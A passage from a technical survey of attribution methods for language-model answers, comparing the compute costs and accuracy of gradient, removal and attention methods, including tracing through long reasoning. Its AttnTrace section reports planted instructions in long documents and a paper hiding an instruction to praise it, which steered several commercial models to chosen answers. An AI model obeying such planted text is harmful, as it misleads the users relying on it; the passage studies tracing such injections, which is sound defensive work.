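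The system discards the queries, hidden states and feed-forward values as soon as it has used them. It also doesn't record the computation graph, the list of operations that back-propagation follows in reverse. Back-propagation therefore treats the cached keys and values as constants. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proves for training that no gradient passes through a prefix held constant in this way. Getting gradients at the passages requires running them again, together with everything after them, while recording the graph.

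Text before the first passage, such as general instructions, can stay in the cache. *GBC* saves memory by running the prompt without gradients and then processing only the input with gradients. The gradients for the later tokens are still exact, because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't depend on later ones. Caching helps little when the passages make up most of the prompt.

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) save memory during fine-tuning by back-propagating through only the last few hundred positions and running all the others without storing activations. This doesn't work for attribution because those other positions include the passages, whose gradients are needed.

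The cache might still save some work, because the chunk method of Li and colleagues starts its backward pass from stored keys and values. It then recomputes one chunk at a time, beginning with the last. With access to the serving system's cache, the program could skip the initial forward pass. However, Li and colleagues had to write their own code for the backward pass, because existing software for managing such caches doesn't support back-propagation.

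The model used to compute gradients can also differ slightly from the one that generated the answer. Belcak and colleagues served GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 with weights compressed to 4 bits. If someone computes gradients with the uncompressed weights, the answer's probability and its sensitivity to each passage may differ from those in the served model.

Because the backward pass multiplies by the model's weights at every layer, only someone who has the weights can run it. This excludes models that companies offer only through an interface, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the company computes the scores itself. An outsider could run the same prompt and answer through an open model, but the gradients would measure the open model's sensitivity to the passages, which may be quite different from the closed model's.

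## How many passes an answer needs, and cheaper substitutes

Scoring the context separately for each answer token takes one backward pass per token, so the compute for one pass over the context is multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer.

### Counting passes for a 300-token answer

Qi and colleagues give the cost of MIRAGE as

cost = 2F + kB

where F is the cost of a forward pass, B is the cost of a backward pass, and k is the number of context-sensitive answer tokens. The two forward passes are the runs with and without the documents. The run without them costs much less than F, since most of the prompt is missing.

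Integrated gradients takes m × n backward passes for m points along the path and n answer tokens. It needs only m forward passes, because one forward pass at each point gives the probabilities of all the answer tokens.

The table compares four schemes for a 300-token answer, using the earlier example model with 8 billion weights and a context of 32,768 tokens. At this length the activations don't fit on one 80 GB GPU, so each backward pass also recomputes the layers and takes about as much compute as 2.5 forward passes. The times assume 0.4 quadrillion operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's theoretical peak.

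| Scheme | Backward passes | Total cost in forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 20 points, every token | 6,000 | 15,000 | 8.5 hours |
| Gradient, every token | 300 | 760 | 25 minutes |
| Gradient, 30 context-sensitive tokens | 30 | 77 | 2.6 minutes |
| Gradient, one summed target | 1 | 3.5 | 7 seconds |

### One target for the whole answer

Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass from the answer's summed log-probability gives the sum of the gradients for its tokens' log-probabilities F₁, …, Fₙ. At context token j, this is

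∇ⱼF = ∇ⱼF₁ + … + ∇ⱼFₙ

Whether the scores also add up depends on how one reduces the vector to a number. Gradient times input is linear too, so the summed target gives the exact total of the separate scores. For a norm,

‖∇ⱼF₁ + … + ∇ⱼFₙ‖ ≤ ‖∇ⱼF₁‖ + … + ‖∇ⱼFₙ‖

and the two sides are equal only if all the nonzero vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose an answer contains the tokens "Berlin" and "1990", and the embeddings have only two numbers each. The gradients at three context tokens might look like this (the values are invented):

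| Context token | Gradient for "Berlin" | Gradient for "1990" | Sum of the norms | Norm of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.7) | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Token C affects both words, but its score is close to zero because the two gradients nearly cancel. Tokens A and B get the same score, and the result doesn't show that A matters for "Berlin" and B for "1990". Signed scores also don't show which token matters for which word.

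In a long answer, many weak effects can also outweigh a strong effect on a single token. Suppose a relevant context token has a gradient norm of 10 for one answer token and 0 for all others, while an irrelevant one has a norm of 1 for each of 300 answer tokens. If those 300 vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a norm of about √300, or 17, and the irrelevant token ranks higher. Running 300 separate passes and adding the norms would be worse, since the irrelevant token would score 300. The extra passes are only worthwhile if the scores for different answer tokens stay separate.

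One target per sentence is a reasonable compromise, since citations usually belong to sentences. A 300-token answer with 15 sentences then takes 15 backward passes. FlashTrace similarly treats a span of output tokens as one target.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses the most thorough method, scoring all previous tokens for every generated token and then averaging the scores for each pair of sentences. If the base method is signed gradient times input, one could get the same averages for the context sentences with fewer backward passes by averaging the targets within each answer sentence and running one pass per sentence. If the base method uses norms, the two procedures give different results.

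### Selecting and batching targets

Selecting the context-sensitive tokens cuts computation about tenfold in the example, and the selection itself adds only a short forward pass. However, the threshold may leave out tokens that came from a document. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Qi and colleagues found that MIRAGE could take as little computation as checking the citations with the entailment model TRUE, or less. They expect the computation to increase significantly with larger models and longer contexts.

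Pramanik and colleagues explain only the first token of each answer in the dataset they built to test HETA. This works when that token settles the answer, as "leaves" does for a question about where photosynthesis takes place, but it would fail for an answer that begins "According to".

Tan and colleagues keep all the targets but process several at once. They put B identical copies of the sequence in a batch and start the backward computation from a different target in each copy. For n targets, this takes n/B passes, rounded up. They used it to trace influence between the hidden states of different layers, but the same technique works from answer tokens to embeddings. The table shows the time in seconds for Qwen3-0.6B on one A100 GPU:

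| Sequence length in tokens | 1 target at a time | 8 at a time | 16 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 | 2.63 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1,508 | 6.23 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

Batching gives a 13-fold speed-up for the shortest sequence but at most 2.3-fold for the longest, where processing 16 targets at a time is slower than processing 8. The speed-up comes only from using parts of the GPU that would otherwise be idle, since the number of operations stays the same, and a long sequence leaves few parts idle. Memory use grows in proportion to the batch size, from 89 MB to 1,290 MB for the longest sequence.

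For long contexts, batching could still avoid repeated recomputation if a program recomputed each layer once and passed the gradients of all 30 targets through it before moving to the next layer. In the example, this would lower the total from 77 to about 48 forward passes. Storing the gradients between layers would take about 8 GB.

Another option is to reduce the computation in each backward pass. *LazyFlash*, a method for fine-tuning, randomly skips blocks of positions in the attention computation, more often where the gradient is small. It scales up the blocks it keeps so that the result is correct on average. The random error can average out over many training steps but not in a single attribution, so the rankings might be less accurate.

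### Narrowing the context first

Halving the context more than halves the computation in a pass. If a low-compute method first reduces 32,768 tokens to the most promising tenth, the backward pass needs about 20 times fewer operations and the program no longer has to recompute the layers.

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of narrowing in *AttriBoT* (2024), though with removal instead of gradients. They wanted to approximate leave-one-out scores without running a large model once per passage. They first removed whole paragraphs and kept those with the largest effects, perhaps two out of ten. Then they removed single sentences from the shortened context.

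The formula for the reduction in computation depends on the number of sentences per paragraph, H, and the share of paragraphs kept. For HotpotQA, where a context has about 41 sentences in 10 paragraphs, keeping a fifth of the paragraphs reduces computation by a factor of about 3.9. If the number of paragraphs kept stays fixed, the factor approaches H as the context grows.

To approximate the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, they also tried using the 8-billion-parameter version to narrow the context to ten sentences. These included 85% of the sentences whose removal had an unusually large effect on the 70B model.

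The other 15% can't be recovered, because a later step can't score a passage that is no longer in the prompt. Duplicates make such losses more likely, because removing either copy alone has little effect, so the method may discard both. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicate text first. One could also recompute the answer's probability with the shortened context. If it has dropped a lot, the narrowing step has probably removed something the answer needs.

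Gradients computed after narrowing also measure the model's sensitivity in the narrowed prompt rather than the original. This could be an advantage if gradient scores are unreliable because long contexts contain many irrelevant passages, but none of the experiments described here tested this.

### Attributing with a smaller model

Qi and colleagues suggested that future work could also save compute by keeping the large model's answer but using a smaller model to compute its probability and gradients. The smaller model doesn't have to be able to write the answer itself.

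*AttriBoT* provides evidence that a smaller model can substitute for a larger one when measuring the effects of removing sentences from the context. On HotpotQA, the effects measured in Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those in the 70B model. The correlation was still 0.88 for a 1B Llama model, which used about a seventieth of the compute. Models from another family, such as Mistral 7B, were somewhat worse substitutes.

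Liu and colleagues combined small models, hierarchical removal, and reuse of the stored keys and values for the text before the removed passage. In theory, reuse should halve the computation. In practice, it made the computation 1.6 times faster. The combination was over 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out with the 70B model, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. With Llama models, no baseline was both faster and more accurate on any of the three datasets. One of the baselines was the gradient norm, with the probability of the whole answer as a single target. However, the contexts averaged only 1,200 to 4,100 tokens.

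These correlations don't necessarily carry over to gradients. Two models can respond similarly to the removal of a sentence and still have different gradients at the original prompt. When the target is a summed log-probability, the factor 1 − p gives the most weight to the tokens with the lowest probability, and these may differ between a small model and a large one. A small model has also memorised fewer facts, so it may depend on a passage that the large model doesn't need.

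*AttnTrace* (2025) used the attention weights of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to explain the answers of closed models. It planted three copies of an instruction in long documents, which led six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to give a chosen wrong answer in 38% to 82% of cases. The attention weights identified 87% to 92% of the passages containing the instruction, and removing the five highest-scored passages lowered the rate of wrong answers to between 0% and 3%. This is a favourable case for a substitute model, because an explicit instruction tends to work on many models. Ordinary evidence may not affect them all in such a similar way.

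### Removing one sentence at a time

ARC-JSD, the sentence-removal method that Li and colleagues compared with MIRAGE, uses only forward passes. For each answer token, it compares the predictions with and without a context sentence, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where P and Q are the two distributions over the vocabulary and M is their average. A sentence's score is the sum of these divergences over the answer tokens.

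The divergence for each token lies between 0 and log 2, or one bit. This bound keeps a single token from dominating the score, as it can with the KL divergence if removing a sentence makes the token almost impossible. Like a norm, the score has no sign.

A forward pass gives the predictions at every answer position, so ARC-JSD can score each sentence for each answer token without extra passes. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", removing the relevant sentence changed the prediction of "two" the most. A backward pass covers all the passages but only one target. Removal therefore takes more passes when there are more passages, while computing a separate gradient for each answer token takes more when the answer is longer.

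The contexts in that comparison's three datasets averaged 4.8, 51 and 94 sentences. ARC-JSD picked the annotated sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than MIRAGE, ContextCite and a method that traces logits through the layers.

Li and colleagues also report that ARC-JSD is up to three times faster, but their operation count overstates the compute MIRAGE needs. They assume the number of backward passes grows with the number of context sentences, while in MIRAGE's own formula it depends on the answer. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, their count implies 187 context-sensitive tokens in the answer to an average MuSiQue prompt, which has 94 context sentences. One of their example answers from MuSiQue has only 21 words. With five context-sensitive tokens, MIRAGE would need the compute of about 12 forward passes and ARC-JSD about 95.

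If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage. But redundant evidence could also make every score low, as it does with leave-one-out.

### Attention weights from random parts of the context

AttnTrace also avoids backward passes. The simplest way to use attention is to average the weights from all answer tokens to all tokens of a passage, over all heads and layers. According to *AttnTrace*, this has two weaknesses. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over the passage dilutes the signal. And if several passages lead to the same answer, they divide the attention between them. In the extreme case where m tokens have identical keys, each gets the same weight, at most 1/m.

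AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. It also draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and runs the model on each one with the answer held fixed. Competing passages then appear together less often. A passage's final score is its average over all 30 samples, counting zero for samples that leave it out. This adds some noise, since a passage that happens to be in 15 samples gets a higher score than an equally important one in 9.

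On the long documents with five planted instructions from TracLLM's tests, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, one summed target | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 |
| Average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 2–3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 |

When two planted texts were needed together, AttnTrace found 98% of them in long documents, as many as TracLLM did, in 21 seconds instead of 389. It did this even though a sample contains both texts only about 16% of the time.

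The number of answer tokens barely affects how much computation attribution takes. For example, GPT-4o mini reviewed an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. Using Llama 3.1 8B in place of GPT-4o mini, AttnTrace traced the review in 36 seconds, and the highest-scored passage contained the instruction.

### When the substitutes are cheaper

For a single summed target, these substitutes take less compute than the gradient only if the context has very few passages. With more targets, the comparison depends on how long the context is and how finely it is divided. The table shows how many separate targets it takes before the gradient needs more compute than the substitutes, using the same 8-billion-parameter model. It assumes about 30 tokens per sentence, as in HotpotQA, and that the program has to recompute the layers only for the longer context.

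| Substitute | 1,250 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-JSD, by sentence | 40 targets (41 sentences) | 430 targets (1,090 sentences) |
| ARC-JSD, by larger passage | 10 targets (10 paragraphs) | 20 targets (50 documents) |
| AttnTrace | 11 targets | 4 targets |

For a short context and an answer with 30 context-sensitive tokens, MIRAGE thus takes slightly less compute than removing each sentence in turn, but removing each paragraph in turn takes only a third as much as MIRAGE. For the long context, removing each sentence takes more compute than 300 separate gradients. Reusing stored keys and values would lower the number of targets above which ARC-JSD takes less compute than gradients. If the speed-up matches the 1.6-fold one that Liu and colleagues measured, that number would fall to about 25 for the short context and 270 for the long one when removing sentences.

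AttnTrace becomes more competitive as the context grows, because each of its runs covers only 40% of the passages and so needs 16% of the attention computation. At 32,768 tokens, its 30 runs take about as much computation as 9.5 full forward passes. That is less than MIRAGE needs for most answers longer than a sentence or two, though AttnTrace gives one score per passage for the whole answer. Averaging the attention weights separately for each answer sentence can identify each sentence's source from the same 30 runs.

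## Answers reached through long reasoning

Many current models write thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer. These tokens are additional possible targets for attribution. They also come between the passages and the answer, so the answer may depend mostly on the reasoning, and only the reasoning may depend directly on the passages.

### How a passage loses credit

Suppose a user asks where the director of the film *The Harbour* was born. Passage 1 states that Anna Keller directed the film, and passage 2 states that Keller was born in Vienna. Other passages give the birthplaces of other directors. The model first writes "The director is Anna Keller" as reasoning and then answers "Vienna". It copied the name from passage 1, but once the name is in its reasoning, it needs only the name and passage 2 to answer.

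The table shows how far the log-probability of each word might fall if one removed a piece of text and left everything else the model wrote in place (the numbers are invented):

| Removed text | Fall for "Keller" | Fall for "Vienna" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 (director) | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| Passage 2 (birthplace) | 0 | 2.25 |
| "Keller" in the reasoning | – | 2.73 |

If we compute attribution only for "Vienna", passage 1 gets almost no credit. But without passage 1, the model would probably have written a different name and then a different city.

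Gradients also miss the influence that passage 1 has on the answer through the choice of the word "Keller", because the backward pass treats generated tokens as fixed inputs. They still capture some of the passage's influence, because the model's internal vectors at the position of "Keller" also contain information from passage 1, which the model can use through attention when it produces the answer.

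### How much credit the reasoning takes

Qwen3-8B answered a variable-tracking question correctly both directly and after reasoning. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP, a modified form of gradient times input, to explain the final answer in each case. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score when the reasoning was short and over 90% when it was long. Evidence recovery, the share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% by score, fell from 26% for the direct answer to below 10% with reasoning.

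These figures illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, because the study used a single example, according to the appendix. The recovery figures also came from removing parts of the input according to the appendix, but from AttnLRP according to the main text.

Passages can also lose much of their share of the attribution score to the reasoning without changing rank. If the reasoning takes 90% of the score, the passages are still ranked correctly as long as they divide the rest in the right proportions. When Liang and colleagues ranked only passage tokens in their variable-tracking tests, AttnLRP found about as much of the evidence as FlashTrace, even though AttnLRP traced nothing through the reasoning.

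### Summing over paths with CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes to restore the lost credit by following influence through the generated text. Its method, CAGE, starts from any attribution method that can score all earlier tokens for one generated token. It applies that method to every generated token and collects the scores in a table T, with one row per generated token. It then replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its sum:

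Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

The entry Aᵢⱼ is the share of the influence on token i that comes directly from token j. With the falls from the example as scores, and ignoring all other text, the shares are:

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | "Keller" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keller" | 1 | 0 | – |
| "Vienna" | 0.004 | 0.450 | 0.546 |

The influence along a path is the product of the influences of its steps. The path from passage 1 through "Keller" to "Vienna" therefore has an influence of 1 × 0.546 = 0.546. Including this path raises passage 1's share of the credit from 0.004, its direct share, to 0.55, compared with 0.45 for passage 2.

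One formula does this for all tokens at once:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and rows of zeros for the prompt tokens make A square. The entries of A² add up all paths with two steps, the entries of A³ add up all paths with three, and so on. The series is finite because influence only runs from earlier tokens to later ones. To explain an answer, CAGE adds up the rows of Y for the answer's tokens and reports the columns for the prompt. In each answer token's row, the entries in these columns sum to 1.

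Filling the table with gradients for 5,000 reasoning tokens would take about seven hours at the speed estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32,768-token context.

In all 120 comparisons on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the base method had better RISE and MAS deletion scores with CAGE than when applied directly. The table shows RISE scores on MoreHopQA questions, where lower is better. "Removal" replaces one sentence at a time with end-of-sequence tokens.

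| Model | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with CAGE | Removal | Removal with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.274 | 0.252 | 0.281 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.297 | 0.271 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

For three of the four models, plain removal did better than integrated gradients with CAGE, so the base method mattered more than the paths. However, the test favours removal because it also replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens.

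Another test used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. It measured the percentage of relevant sentences that received a score within 50% of an equal share. With integrated gradients, CAGE raised this from 55% to 64% for the 3B Llama model and from 38% to 41% for the 4B Qwen model, but did not improve it for either 8B model.

### FlashTrace

FlashTrace avoids the large table by explaining a whole span of text at once. It estimates contributions from the attention weights and vectors of the forward pass. It runs no backward pass, so it is not a gradient method.

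For each position i, an attention head adds up the vectors αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on source token j and vⱼ is a transformed copy of that token's vector. Since vⱼ is the same for every i, the total that token j sends to a span S is

zⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ (summed over the positions i in S)

FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights, which are single numbers, and multiply by the vector only once, however long the span is. It then compares zⱼ with y, the sum of the span's own vectors in that layer:

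score = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − zⱼ‖₁)

Token j's score is the amount by which the L1 norm of y would shrink without that token. If y is (3, 1), a contribution of (2, 0) scores 2, while a contribution of (−1, 0), which points against y, scores 0. FlashTrace normalises the scores and sums them over heads and layers.

It handles reasoning in "hops". The initial run explains the answer and assigns a share ρ₀ of the score to reasoning tokens. The next run explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by the score it has just received. If w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the prompt's scores from successive runs, the final scores are

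w = w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

For the film question, one hop would convert the example's shares to 0.55 and 0.45, the same values CAGE gives. Pan and colleagues use one hop by default, so in longer chains, any score that the hop assigns to earlier reasoning tokens never reaches a passage.

For a 5,000-token output span, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds. IFR, an older method that computes similar scores for one target token at a time, took over 38 minutes, and Pan and colleagues give a time of over ten hours for integrated gradients. The prompt had only 100 tokens, so this test measures running time on a long output rather than a long context. On HotpotQA prompts of 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6.

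Whether FlashTrace is more accurate than IFR depends on the measure, as it did in the comparison with AttnLRP. In Pan and colleagues' variable-tracking test, IFR recovered only 14% to 25% of the evidence, far less than FlashTrace. In Liang and colleagues' version of the test, IFR recovered 79% on average, slightly more than FlashTrace. In Pan and colleagues' HotpotQA test, IFR recovered 27% and had a RISE of 0.074, while FlashTrace recovered 38% and had a RISE of 0.033.

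It's also doubtful that the hops deserve the credit. Pan and colleagues write that direct attribution performs poorly and that one hop improves it significantly, but their own figures for MoreHopQA don't show this:

| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, 1 hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, 3 hops | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| IFR traced through every reasoning token | 0.116 | 0.193 |

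FlashTrace's improvement over IFR appeared even without any hops, so it must come mainly from scoring the answer as a span. Tracing did help IFR when Pan and colleagues followed every reasoning token separately, but this took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace may lose most of that benefit by merging the reasoning into one weighted sum. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that FlashTrace spreads its scores too thinly when many tokens each contribute a little. They also acknowledge that opposing vectors in a span could cancel, although they did not see this harm their results.

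### What the paths assume

CAGE and FlashTrace both discard negative influence. If a passage makes a reasoning step less likely, and that step would make the answer less likely, then the passage supports the answer. The chain rule would multiply the two negative numbers to get a positive one, but both methods set them to zero, so the passage gets no credit for this support.

The argument for discarding negative values is that they make sums over paths explode or change sign. CAGE's ablation supports only part of this. With removal scores on Qwen 3 8B, RISE was 0.186 for the full method, 0.212 without dividing the rows by their sums, and 0.214 when the negative values were also kept. Most of the benefit therefore came from the division. With integrated gradients multiplied by attention, all three versions scored about 0.35. The ablation did not test a version that keeps the signs but still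 limits the size of each row, such as by dividing by the sum of absolute values.

The division also prevents CAGE from showing that a reasoning step came from the model's memory rather than from a passage. Suppose the model could already name the director of *The Harbour* without the passages, and passage 1 only raised the probability of "Keller" from 0.97 to 0.98. Passage 1 would still get all the credit for the name, because the row has to sum to one and no other passage has a positive score.

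Multiplying and adding shares also treats influence as linear, so redundant text is a problem here too. If the reasoning mentions Keller twice, the link from each mention to "Vienna" may look weak, even though the answer depends on the name. Models often restate earlier results in their reasoning, so this problem may be common.

Finally, a path can credit a passage that did not affect the answer, even if every link in the path is real. This can happen when the units are whole sentences, as in CAGE's experiments. Suppose a reasoning sentence takes the director's name from passage 1 and the film's release date from passage 3, and the answer uses only the name. Passage 3 still gets credit, because it influenced the sentence and the sentence influenced the answer.

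Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, test the individual links between sentences with a method called AttriCoT. It deletes each sentence of the input and the response in turn and measures the change in the average log-probability of every later sentence. One forward pass per deletion covers all the later sentences, so the number of passes grows with the number of sentences rather than the number of pairs. AttriCoT then fits a linear model to the results, a choice that Wei and colleagues list as a limitation.

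The evaluation compared AttriCoT with prompting and with an existing method that measures the KL divergence after masking a sentence. The test removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. This measure suits AttriCoT, which ranks sentences by that quantity. AttriCoT beat the other methods in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A shortcut that changed only the attention weights in one layer scored 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT on the one dataset where it was tested.

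Wei and colleagues also found that the influence of the input, relative to that of earlier output, started high, fell, then rose again. It peaked between 50% and 80% of the way through the response, perhaps because the models were checking their answers against the question. The inputs were questions without retrieved documents, but if models return to documents in the same way, gradients of late reasoning tokens would still reach the passages directly.

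Removal tests of this kind keep the rest of the response in place, so they don't show what the model would have concluded without the passage. Finding that out requires deleting the passage and having the model reason again, several times if it picks tokens at random. Wei and colleagues note that such resampling takes significantly more compute.

### Agents and images

Attribution can also miss sources from earlier turns of a conversation. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this failure "provenance collapse" in *Tokengeist*. In their example, an airline agent promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Single-pass attribution traced this claim to the message that confirmed the cancellation, which did not mention insurance. The claim came from the customer's health reasons and an insurance record, which the agent had combined in an intermediate turn.

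Tokengeist attributes the claim to earlier turns, then repeats this for up to three of the highest-scoring turns, and continues until it reaches the user or the system instructions. When it reaches a tool's output, it continues from the request that produced that output. Most of the underlying methods use attention weights, and none uses gradients. Across four models, the share of original sources found rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. Selecting more turns tends to raise this share by itself, but a measure that also penalises false links rose by 23 to 44 percentage points with the two best attention methods. Language models produced the reference paths, so the scores measure agreement with those annotations, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, rather than what caused the claim.

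VTRACE, the method introduced in *Tracing the Evidence*, extends path sums to models that reason about images. Its formula,

R = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

adds up all paths as CAGE does, but W contains attention-based scores divided by the largest one, and the factor γ sets how much longer paths count. In one example, an image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence and 2nd with all paths included. In an ablation on images and text together, leaving out the indirect paths raised the area under the deletion curve from 0.187 to 0.273. This is much stronger evidence for tracing than FlashTrace's hops provide, though for a different kind of model.

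### Scoring the reasoning and the answer together

A simpler option is to explain the whole response, including the reasoning. If C is the prompt, T the reasoning and O the answer, the target score is

log p(T, O | C) = log p(T | C) + log p(O | C, T)

In the film example, removing passage 1 lowers this target by 2.28 + 0.02 = 2.30, and removing passage 2 lowers it by 2.25. Passage 1 gets credit through the word it caused, so there is no need to multiply influences along a path. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, as with any summed target. Signed methods such as DeltaTrace, which uses this target for most of its tests, also keep negative influence.

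The disadvantage is that the target covers everything the model wrote. Suppose the model first considered another film with the same title, copied its director's name from passage 4, and then dropped the idea. Passage 4 would get about as much credit as passage 1, although it had no part in the conclusion. In a response with thousands of reasoning tokens and a one-word answer, such abandoned ideas could easily dominate the scores. The whole response is the right target for checking the reasoning, but it is less suitable for finding out only where "Vienna" came from.

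One could combine the two approaches by weighting each reasoning token t by its importance to the answer:

F = log p(O | C, T) + Σₜ wₜ log p(t | C, earlier reasoning)

A backward pass from the answer already produces gradients at the reasoning tokens, which could serve as the weights wₜ. A second backward pass from F, with the weights held constant, would then score the passages. The total would be two backward passes, compared with thousands for CAGE with gradients. The name from passage 4 should get a low weight. However, the weights would still measure only sensitivity, so a name that the reasoning repeats several times might get too little weight. None of the papers discussed here tests this combination.
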